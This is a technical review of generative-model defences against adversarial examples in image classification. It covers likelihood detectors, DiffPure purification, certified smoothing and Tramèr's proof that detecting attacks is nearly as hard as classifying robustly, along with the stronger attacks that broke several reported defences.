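MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, so Fetaya and colleagues built a dataset whose images are much harder to predict as a whole than MNIST's, but whose digits are about as easy to classify. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, sometimes blurred.

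| Images | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on unblurred photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84% | 3.53 |

When the backgrounds were left unblurred, blends of two images behaved just as they did on CIFAR-10, even though the classifier was 98% accurate. Poor classification therefore can't explain the problem, but detail unrelated to the label can. The experiment tested blends, not attacks, so it only indirectly supports this explanation of why the boundary attack succeeded.

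Fetaya and colleagues say the cause is the share of the uncertainty that the label removes, which they say is large on MNIST. Measured in bits, that share is small on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their model uses about 1,100 bits to encode a digit, and the label can account for at most 3.3 of them. The datasets differ more clearly in how much worse than the average a cut-off must be to accept all the test images. On MNIST, a cut-off about 300 bits worse accepted every digit, while on CIFAR-10 a cut-off about 1,400 bits worse still rejected a fifth of the photographs.

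Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the blending problem can't explain the lack of robustness. In their diffusion model, blends of 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images generally scored lower than the real images, as they should. Yet projected gradient descent with ε = 8 fooled the classifier on all 216 images they tried. (They used so few because computing one gradient took about 90 minutes.) However, they attacked only the classification, so the result does not show how many of the attacked images a likelihood cut-off would have rejected.

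### Analysis by synthesis

The clearest success for a generative classifier is on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit, with hidden codes of only eight numbers. To classify an image, their system searches each autoencoder for the code that best reproduces the image, then picks the digit whose autoencoder gives the best result. They call this analysis by synthesis. The search tries thousands of random codes and refines the most promising one by gradient descent. It replaces the encoder, a neural network that an attacker could fool.

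Leaving aside constants and a term for how probable the code is, the score for digit $c$ is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\min_z \|G_c(z) - x\|^2,$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the image that the decoder produces from code $z$. This score can change only gradually. An attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ can put it at most $r$ further from the nearest image of the correct digit and at most $r$ closer to the nearest image of a wrong one. If those distances start at $e$ and $d$, the answer can't change until

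$$r \geq \frac{d-e}{2}.$$

For example, if the decoders' closest "3" is 2 away from the image and their closest "8" is 5 away, no change smaller than 1.5 can turn the answer from "3" to "8". Schott and colleagues derive such a bound for each image, including the code term and assuming that the search finds the best code. Glow offers no comparable protection, since changes of two brightness levels raised its score for a photograph from 3.4 to 14 bits per dimension.

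They ran many attacks on each classifier and kept the best result for each image. The table gives the resulting robust accuracy under three limits, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | No attack | Euclidean distance up to 1.5 | Each pixel up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels, any amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
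| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network (Madry) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Neither version does well under all three limits. A change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels adds up to a Euclidean distance of 8.4, far more than the gradual score can tolerate, and accuracy without rounding falls to 8%. Rounding raises it to 77%, but rounding alone takes an ordinary network to 64%, so most of that protection has little to do with density. The results for Euclidean distance and for single pixels are harder to attribute to anything other than density. Many of the adversarial digits also look ambiguous to people, as they should if the classifier is sound.

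Like all robust accuracies, these figures are upper bounds, and the search for a code makes them less certain because attackers have no simple gradient to follow through it. Schott and colleagues designed an attack for their own system, but Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, found a more effective one. Their attack lets the search finish, then goes back a little way and repeats the last steps while tracking how the final code depends on the image. They tested it mainly on two-class problems, such as telling 3 from 5. They also found "holes" among the codes of such defences, which decode to images outside the training distribution or even to classes the model has never seen, so an input that closely matches a decoded image is not guaranteed to be natural.

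Nobody has fully reproduced this success on photographs. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that using one autoencoder per class would not scale well to more classes or more complex images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance measures similarity well between digits but poorly between photographs, where a small shift of the camera can change most of the pixels. They also mention Chen and colleagues' hypothesis that robust generative classifiers need short codes, but their own diffusion model has as many hidden dimensions as the image has pixel values.

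### Deep Bayes and its break

Li and colleagues built faster generative classifiers from variational autoencoders and called them deep Bayes. Their most robust design generates both the image $x$ and the label $y$ from a hidden code $z$:

$$p(x,y,z) = p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid z).$$

The model kept 30% accuracy on MNIST under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while the other three designs kept 2–7%. When it only had to tell airplanes from frogs, it kept 84% at about ε = 13. A variant of gradient descent with momentum cut the MNIST figure to 5%, which suggests that better attacks might do more damage.

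The system's score for each label combines four terms: the error in rebuilding the image, the error in predicting the label from the code, and two terms for the probability of the code. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the label error mattered, because the other terms hardly differed between labels. As in the 20-bit calculation, most of the likelihood describes the picture, so it cancels when the classifier compares labels. The answer therefore depends on a small network that predicts the label from the code, and this network is as easy to fool as any other.

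An attack on the label error alone cut accuracy below 5% on MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10, with a limit of ε = 8. The CIFAR-10 test used the version that works on an ordinary classifier's features.

Li and colleagues paired the classifier with several detectors. The best one compares the classifier's label probabilities for an image with the average for the predicted label, so it does not measure density. It detected only 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images from the attack on the label error, even though that attack was not designed to evade the detector. Tramèr and colleagues then used feature matching to fool the classifier and detector together on every CIFAR-10 image.

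On MNIST, an adaptive attack succeeded about 90% of the time. Its failures came from randomness in the system, which draws ten random codes for each label and so gives varying answers. The system mislabelled even unaltered digits 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same digit repeatedly until the system made a mistake. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random draws, which did not change the system's accuracy, the attack succeeded every time.

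### Scoring only what bears on the label

If irrelevant detail obscures the label's effect on likelihood, a defender can try to leave that detail out of the score. Measuring density in a classifier's features does this, but it also accepts any image whose features look natural. Fetaya and colleagues tried a similar approach in a flow model by reserving a few dimensions for the label, but the boundary attack still succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

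A likelihood ratio keeps the pixels and subtracts the unwanted part. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) treats an input as a background $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$ that are independent of each other. It trains a second model $p_0$ on randomly altered copies of the training data, with enough alteration to destroy the meaning but preserve the general statistics. If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels:

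$$\ln p(x) - \ln p_0(x) \approx \ln p(x_S) - \ln p_0(x_S).$$

Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor instead of a trained background model. They object that a background model needs two extra settings and has to capture the background as well as the main model does. In photographs, the object and its background are also rarely independent. For example, airplanes tend to appear against sky.

Subtracting the background can make detection worse. *Resultant* (2024) works out how much the ratio widens the average gap between legitimate inputs and outliers, compared with plain likelihood:

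$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}[\ln p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{legitimate}}[\ln p_0(x)].$$

The ratio therefore helps on average only if the background model scores outliers higher than legitimate inputs. Images of house numbers probably meet this condition when the legitimate inputs are CIFAR-10 photographs, because the house-number images are smoother. Ordinary adversarial images may not meet it, because they contain noise, which tends to lower the score under any image model. Subtracting the background score could therefore remove part of the signal that made it easy to catch attackers who didn't know about the defence. The outcome would depend on how much noise the background model was trained on.

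It is also unclear how well such corrections detect differences in meaning. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* tested several detection methods on synthetic images designed to differ in meaning but hardly at all in background or texture. The results differed greatly from those of the standard comparisons. The usual explanation for failure is that detectors favour simple outliers, but it could not apply here because the outliers were slightly more complex than the legitimate images. The paper concludes that earlier tests had not properly measured sensitivity to meaning.

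For text, *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) trains the background model on sentences in which some words have been replaced at random, with common words more likely to be chosen as replacements. In the 50-token message, much of the surprisal of the unchanged words would cancel, so the one altered word would count for more. But both models would assign a low probability to a rare word, so the ratio would discount the rarity that exposes many word-substitution attacks. The change from "now" to "not" would be no easier to catch, because both words are common and both sentences are ordinary English.

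An adaptive attacker can add the likelihood ratio to the joint objective and raise it by increasing the main model's likelihood or by decreasing the background model's. The second option does not exist against plain likelihood, which falls with every kind of oddity in an image. An oddity that lowers both likelihoods still raises the ratio if it lowers the background model's by a larger factor.

Taken to its limit, removing irrelevant content leaves nothing for the detector to add. Suppose that the background model is the same generative model without the label. By Bayes' rule,

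$$\ln\frac{q(x \mid y)}{q(x)} = \ln\frac{q(y \mid x)}{q(y)}.$$

The right-hand side is the generative classifier's confidence in the label, apart from a constant. Everything unrelated to the label has cancelled, so the detector accepts an image exactly when that classifier is confident enough. The attacker therefore has to fool a second classifier instead of a density model. A score that keeps more information about the image is harder to fool, but it also brings back the ordinary variation among images that made the label's effect hard to detect.

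## Repairing inputs with a generative model

A defender can also use a generative model without setting a threshold. Purification uses the model to repair every input before classification, so the system always gives an answer and raises no false alarms. However, the repair can damage legitimate images and lower accuracy on them.

If $r(x')$ is the repaired image, the attacker needs an $x'$ within ε of the original for which

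$$J(r(x')) < 0.$$

The attacker no longer has to evade a detector, so there is no weight λ to tune. But the error has to survive the repair, and the search has to run through $r$, which may involve hundreds of steps. Several high robustness figures for purification came from flawed attack searches.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend repairs an image one pixel at a time, changing each value by at most 16 levels to make the image as probable as possible under the PixelCNN. Song and colleagues thought a gradient attack on the whole system was impractical, partly because the gradient vanishes over so many steps. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it reaches the input. An attack that follows such a gradient barely changes the image, so the defence looks strong even if many images would defeat it.

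Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem with a gradient-free attack, which makes random changes to the pixels and uses their effects to decide how to alter the image. The attack cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%. It is slow because each trial requires a complete repair, and the researchers warn that a search using more computation might find more errors.

One defence, which had won a competition, used a neural network to clean adversarial images before classification. It kept accuracy at 75% on ImageNet when the attacker had prepared the images against the classifier alone. But the cleaning network has ordinary gradients, so an attacker could run projected gradient descent directly through both networks, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

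Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on missing, random or vanishing gradients, which is generally called gradient masking. Against PixelDefend they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real repair but computes the gradient as if the repair had left the image unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still works over many steps as long as the repaired image resembles the input. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network with PixelDefend to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

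Defense-GAN uses the generator of a generative adversarial network, which turns a short code into an image. The defence searches for the code whose image best matches the input, then classifies the generated image. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator can itself produce images that closely resemble a real digit but get the wrong label. A perfect repair would return such an image unchanged and so offer no protection. In practice the search for the code is imperfect and spoils many of these images, so their BPDA attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

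One sign that the search for an adversarial input is failing is that an attack without gradients beats one that has them. Another is that an attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails, even though it could simply replace the image.

### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which repairs images with a diffusion model. It first mixes the input with Gaussian noise $z$:

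$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z.$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither model needs to be retrained or to see an attack beforehand.

The added noise does not hide an attack by itself, even though it is larger than the attack at most pixels. With a common noise schedule, 100 steps of noise bring α down to about 0.90. Relative to the image, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, while an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 had an average Euclidean length of about 1.08, for pixel values from 0 to 1. On that scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 in any one direction, including the direction of the attack. The average attack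 is therefore more than six standard deviations long, and the denoiser has to remove it.

The denoiser's output is tied to the gradient of a log-density. If $x_\sigma$ is an image with noise of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the clean image is

$$D(x_\sigma) = x_\sigma + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of natural images after adding that much noise. Denoising therefore moves the image uphill in log-density, but it is the log-density of noisy images, and the model learns the gradient directly without computing the density.

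If the data are Gaussian, a denoiser for noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies any displacement from the mean by $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ in a direction where the data have standard deviation $s$. With $\sigma = 0.17$, it keeps 97% of a displacement where $s = 1$ but only 0.3% where $s = 0.01$. It therefore removes almost all of an adversarial change in directions where natural images hardly vary, but very little in directions where they vary widely.

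PixelDefend searches for the most probable image near the input. DiffPure adds fresh noise at each denoising step, so it produces one of many plausible images. This randomness should make DiffPure less likely than PixelDefend to drift towards the smooth images to which density models assign too much probability.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as the noise increases. The same holds for photographs of cats and dogs, so too much noise also removes the features that distinguish them. The defender has to choose a noise level that removes most of the attack but leaves the animal recognisable.

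### DiffPure under stronger attacks

An exact gradient through DiffPure requires the intermediate results of about 100 runs of a large neural network, which is more than most graphics cards can hold. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the repair. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

The adjoint gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately a computer solves the equation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the gradient through a shorter version of the repair that takes fewer, larger steps. With the same type of attack, robust accuracy was 74.38% using adjoint gradients and 46.84% using gradients from the shorter version.

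Their attack also averages over the defence's randomness. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise. The attacker runs DiffPure on the same image 20 times, averages the gradients, and looks for a change that works on most draws. AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks that Nie and colleagues had used, was much weaker and left accuracy at 63.60%.

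BPDA, the attack that had broken PixelDefend, left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy. BPDA relies on the repaired image staying close to the input, but Liu and Wei found that DiffPure-style repair increases the distance between attacked images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. Other defences had used BPDA results as evidence of their robustness. When Lee and Kim attacked with direct gradients instead, accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06% for GDMP, a diffusion defence, and from 47.18% to 0% for DISCO, which repairs images without a diffusion model.

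Two more attacks gave similar figures for DiffPure. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) reported 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024), which also judged earlier tests insufficient, estimated 45.83%, according to Liu and Wei.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the exact gradient in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their program saves only the image at each step, then works backwards and recomputes one step at a time. Its memory use stays constant however long the repair is, and its running time roughly doubles.

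| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Through a shorter repair | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | Adjoint method, with an added loss on intermediate images | 46.88% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 42.75% |

These figures come from different samples of about 500 images, and each has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could explain much of the gap between 46.84% and 42.75%. Du and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rerunning Lee and Kim's attack on their own 510 images. That attack left accuracy at 50.59%, and using the exact gradient lowered it by about eight more points.

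They also scored the defence differently, repairing each image 50 times and averaging the classifier's outputs, which made the system almost deterministic. This raised accuracy on clean images from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%, because attacked images that the classifier got wrong after most repairs were now wrong almost every time. Under a weaker attack, limited to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the classifier got most images right after most repairs, so averaging raised robust accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%.

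An evaluation can also make an attack look too strong. When Du and colleagues rescored the images from *DiffAttack* in this way, robust accuracy was 61.57%, well above the published 46.88%. A test that records a success the first time the classifier errs also counts successes that depend on a lucky draw of the noise. Whether those should count depends on the attacker's situation, such as whether they can resubmit the same image. An image that fools the system on 30% of draws has a 97% chance of fooling it at least once in ten submissions.

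The exact-gradient attack did more damage to two other repair methods. Accuracy under attack was 35.29% with a discrete diffusion model, which removes noise in a fixed number of steps instead of solving an equation. It was 6.08% with an energy-based model, which repairs an image by lowering its energy over 1,500 noisy steps. The energy-based model's original evaluation, which used BPDA, had given 54.90%.

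Du and colleagues had to retrain the energy-based model for this test. Each repair step uses the gradient of the energy, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient. The original network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero and the exact gradient gives the attacker no more information than BPDA does. The retrained network is smooth. Its accuracy against BPDA was 49.80%, close to the original's, so it is probably a fair substitute, but the experiment doesn't show that the original model's accuracy would fall to 6%.

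On ImageNet at ε = 4, the exact attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier (originally 40.93%) and 34% with another (originally 44.39%). These tests used only 100 images.

### Why diffusion keeps some robustness

DiffPure's 43% robust accuracy is far above PixelDefend's 9–10%. Randomness is one possible explanation. In Liu and Wei's tests on CIFAR-10, a discrete diffusion model kept 71.9% robust accuracy against plain projected gradient descent and 59.3% when the attack averaged over the noise. When they fixed the noise in advance and let the attacker use it, robust accuracy fell to 23.7%.

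They conclude that most of the reported robustness is gradient masking and that 23.7% is the genuine part. I think this is too harsh on the defence. A defender can draw fresh noise for every input, and the noise then plays the part of the secret key in Kerckhoffs' principle. Let $a(\delta, \xi)$ be 1 if the system is right when the attacker adds δ and the defender draws noise ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then

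$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\Bigl[\min_\delta a(\delta,\xi)\Bigr] \;\leq\; \min_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[a(\delta,\xi)\bigr].$$

The fixed-noise test estimates accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise. That accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against an attacker who doesn't, and any attack that averages over the noise gives an upper bound. For a single repair by a discrete diffusion model, the exact-gradient attack gave an upper bound of 40.20%. If that model is comparable to the one in the fixed-noise test, accuracy with fresh noise probably lies between about 24% and 40%.

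Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because the energy-based repair is random too and kept only 6%.

The part that survives with fixed noise seems to come from compression. Liu and Wei changed images slightly at random, repaired them all with the same noise, and found that the results lay about a quarter as far apart as the inputs. The classifier therefore faces a much smaller change than the attacker made. More noise gives more compression and more robustness:

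| Noise steps | Size of a random change after repair | Robust accuracy, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

Two other ways of running the diffusion model followed nearly the same curve. Liu and Wei predicted robust accuracy from the compression and the size of change that the classifier tolerates on its own. For the three versions at 100 steps, they predicted 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and measured 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

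Compression depends in turn on the learned density. As in the Gaussian example, the gradient shrinks changes that lead off the data manifold and mostly preserves those along it. Du and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong density by repairing attacked CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food. Accuracy on these images was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.89% for one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The food model also gave lower accuracy on clean images, 82.75% instead of about 91%, but that accounts for less than a third of the loss on attacked images.

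Diffusion purification therefore needs less from its density model than a detector does. A detector needs low scores for every improbable input, even very strange ones, while purification needs gradients that point in roughly the right direction for slightly altered natural images with added noise much like the noise used in training. Purification still cannot correct errors caused by changes along the manifold, since the gradient leaves those changes in place.

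Image compression offers a test without randomness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) passed ImageNet photographs through lossy compressors before classifying them. Some compressors are designed only to keep the image close to the original, while others are also trained to fill in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree. Two of the compressors have adjustable realism. At ε = 8, raising it increased robust accuracy from 8.60% to 21.18% for one and from 12.20% to 21.10% for the other. With ordinary JPEG compression, robust accuracy was 0.24%.

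Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself protects the classifier because it keeps the repaired images within the distribution of natural ones. Liu and Wei found no consistent relationship between robustness and how closely the repaired images matched the natural distribution, although they only compared diffusion models. The compression results also need stronger tests, because the attacks took ten steps by default, while Lee and Kim used 200. At ε = 16, even the realistic compressors kept at most 8%.

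### A 2026 defence and adversarial training

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure. To preserve the image, the early denoising steps pull the result towards a point a short random distance from the input. The pull has to stop after these steps because the input may contain the attack. With the pull applied at every step, the diffusion model rebuilt the attack and robust accuracy was close to zero.

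*NADD* reports a record robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at ε = 4, measured with AutoAttack. Lee and Kim had shown that AutoAttack is a poor test of randomised repairs, and the paper's CIFAR-10 results show the same problem. The table compares the defence with the strongest adversarially trained networks in the paper, at ε = 8.

| Defence | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
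|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Smaller | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| NADD | Smaller | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |
| Adversarial training | Larger | 92.22% | 69.97% | 66.56% |
| NADD | Larger | 90.68% | 60.01% | 70.98% |

AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks more than projected gradient descent does, as expected of a stronger attack. But it lowers NADD's accuracy by 11 points less, which suggests that NADD's randomness is defeating the attack. Accuracy measured under either attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the better estimate. On the lower figures, adversarial training leads by about four points with the smaller classifier and nearly seven with the larger one, although the larger network used extra training data.

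Purification compares better with adversarial training when the attack has a Euclidean limit of 0.5. NADD's lower figure is 81.03% with the smaller classifier, compared with 78.80% for adversarial training, and the two are about level with the larger classifier. Adversarial training also has to be done for a particular kind of limit, while one purifier can defend against several.

NADD was tested better than DiffPure originally was. Its repair takes fewer than 40 steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients, and they averaged over 20 draws of the noise. But they leave attacks tailored to the added noise or to the pull towards the input for future work. They say the defence does not rely on gradient masking, yet they suggest extra noise helps by disrupting attacks that depend on estimates from the diffusion model. An attack with fixed noise would show how much of the 59.52%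 depends on this disruption.

The robustness of adversarially trained networks is easier to measure accurately, since they have no random step or long repair. Uesato and colleagues ran their gradient-free attack on one, and it succeeded where projected gradient descent had failed on only 0.2% of images. The adversarial-training results in *NADD* are several years old, so adversarial training's lead over purification may now be larger. Generative models have also contributed to progress in adversarial training by producing extra training images. Nie and colleagues mention work in which diffusion models were the best source of such images.

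### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model can also do the classifying. The system adds noise $z$ to the image, asks the model to predict the noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{t,z}\,\|z - z_\theta(x_t, t, y)\|^2.$$

The error is part of a bound on the image's likelihood under each label, so the method is a generative classifier. Using the same noise for every label helps because most of the error does not depend on the label and cancels in the comparison.

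Liu and Wei mention such classifiers as robust alternatives to purification. They are hard to attack properly for the same reasons as DiffPure, because their output depends on random noise and many runs of a large network. Zimmermann and colleagues tested a diffusion classifier that misclassified every image under attack, but it computed likelihoods by solving an equation, so its failure does not show whether the classifiers Liu and Wei mention would also fail.

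### A certificate from the noise

Denoised smoothing provides a robustness guarantee that none of the purification results above can offer. The system adds independent Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, denoises and classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Liu and Wei recount that Carlini, Tramèr and others obtained useful certified robustness in 2022 by using a diffusion model as the denoiser.

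Suppose that a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies of a photograph get the label "truck". If an attacker adds a change δ, the share is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The most common label therefore can't change as long as

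$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, no change shorter than 0.58 can alter the answer, whichever method the attacker uses.

The proof relies only on the noise. The noisy copies of the original and of the attacked image form two overlapping Gaussian clouds, and a small δ shifts one only slightly from the other. The denoiser and classifier process a given noisy copy the same way whichever cloud it came from. The worst case is a system that is right on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and wrong on the other, and the formula gives its accuracy after the shift.

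This argument holds even if the diffusion model is wrong about which images are probable. A better model cleans the copies more accurately, which raises $p$ and extends the guarantee to larger changes, while a useless model would leave $p$ too low to guarantee anything. Errors in the learned density can therefore make the certificate smaller but can't make it false, whereas a detector can fail because of a single region where the learned density is too high. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a photograph that the system already mislabels will stay mislabelled.

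The guaranteed distance is short compared with the 1.74 that an attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8. The defender can only estimate $p$ by sampling, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the certified distance at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. Certifying the full 1.74 would therefore take noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.46, or 117 brightness levels, which would destroy most of the detail in a 32×32 photograph. DiffPure also starts by adding Gaussian noise, so a vote over many of its repairs could be certified too. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, so the certified distance would be at most about 0.65.

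## Whether detecting attacks is easier than classifying correctly

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting attacks is closer in difficulty to classifying correctly than it seems. Given unlimited computing time, a detector that withstands every change up to ε could be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. Detection seems easier because a detector only has to flag an altered photograph of a truck, while a classifier or purifier has to recover the truck. Carlini and Wagner observed in 2017 that researchers had turned to detection because most attempts to classify adversarial inputs correctly had failed.

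### From a detector to a classifier

The theorem treats the detector and its classifier as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean images on which it is robust. A system that rejects everything scores zero, because it also rejects the clean images.

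Given an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search for an image $x'$ within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

The new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy with detection at ε. To see why, take a clean image $x$ on which the detector is robust at ε, and suppose an attacker moves it by at most ε/2 to $\hat{x}$. The new classifier could go wrong in three ways, and each contradicts the detector's robustness:

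- The detector accepts $\hat{x}$ and mislabels it. But $\hat{x}$ is within ε of $x$, where the detector makes no such mistakes.
- The search finds an $x'$ that the detector mislabels. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \leq \varepsilon$, so $x'$ is also too close to $x$ for this to happen.
- The search finds nothing. But $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$, so the detector must have rejected the clean image.

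Clean accuracy doesn't fall either, because the new classifier copies the detector's answer whenever the detector accepts.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two bits are flipped, the receiver can detect the error because the result is not a valid message. Choosing the nearest valid message corrects the error only if one bit was flipped. In Tramèr's construction, the images that the detector accepts correspond to the valid messages.

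The search makes the classifier impractical because, with ε = 8, it may have to consider $9^{3072}$ images for a single CIFAR-10 photograph. If the detector is a density threshold, the construction is also a form of purification, since it replaces an improbable image with a nearby one whose density is above the threshold. PixelDefend does something similar with a much cruder search. If a robust density detector existed, a thorough enough search could succeed where PixelDefend failed.

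### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier labels any image within ε/2 of it differently. If an attacker moves $x$ by at most ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label, then the classifier gives that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the result, including the one halfway back to $x$. That halfway image is also within ε/2 of $x$, which contradicts the assumption that the classifier is robust at ε/2.

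This detector gains robustness but loses clean accuracy. It rejects every clean image that lies too close to a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. A classifier with 94% clean accuracy and 85% robust accuracy at ε/2 would become a detector with 85% clean accuracy. That detector would reject at least 9% of clean images, far above a 1% false positive rate.

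Tramèr states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof also requires an input halfway between the original and the altered one. It therefore fails for some measures that increase in whole steps. For example, if distance is the number of changed words, no text lies exactly halfway along a three-word change.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, study a detector that searches within distance ε of each incoming image for one that the classifier labels differently. No successful attack within ε can evade it, because the search would find the original image. But the detector also rejects every clean image that has an adversarial version within ε, which for an undefended classifier is nearly all of them. The search is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. On small networks, however, a pool of seven ordinary attacks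 overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labelled image by only 2–5% on average, so an approximate version may be workable.

### Testing a claim against the best classifiers

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at ε = 4. Defence B can also reject images, and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at ε = 8. At the time, the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at ε = 4, so most researchers would have doubted A immediately. By the theorem, B implies a classifier as robust as A, though not necessarily as fast, so B deserves the same doubt.

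The PixelCNN detector shows how a claim like B's can arise. It caught 99.7% of images from an attacker unaware of the detector at ε = 8 and rejected 1% of clean ones. Song and colleagues' classifier mislabelled 8% of clean images. Subtracting all three kinds of error from 100% leaves about 91% robust accuracy with detection. Anyone who treated the unaware attacker as the worst case would in effect have been claiming a classifier with about 91% robust accuracy at ε = 4. The adaptive attack, which the detector never caught, showed that the claim was false.

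Classifiers have improved since 2022. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at ε = 8. Its accuracy at ε = 4 must lie between the two. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which introduced that model, also reports that a smaller network had 84.6% accuracy without an attack, 68.9% at ε = 4 and 49.1% at ε = 8, so 44% of the total loss had occurred by ε = 4. If the top model loses accuracy in the same proportion, it has about 85% accuracy at ε = 4. Defence B would then still imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard, but by about five percentage points instead of eleven.

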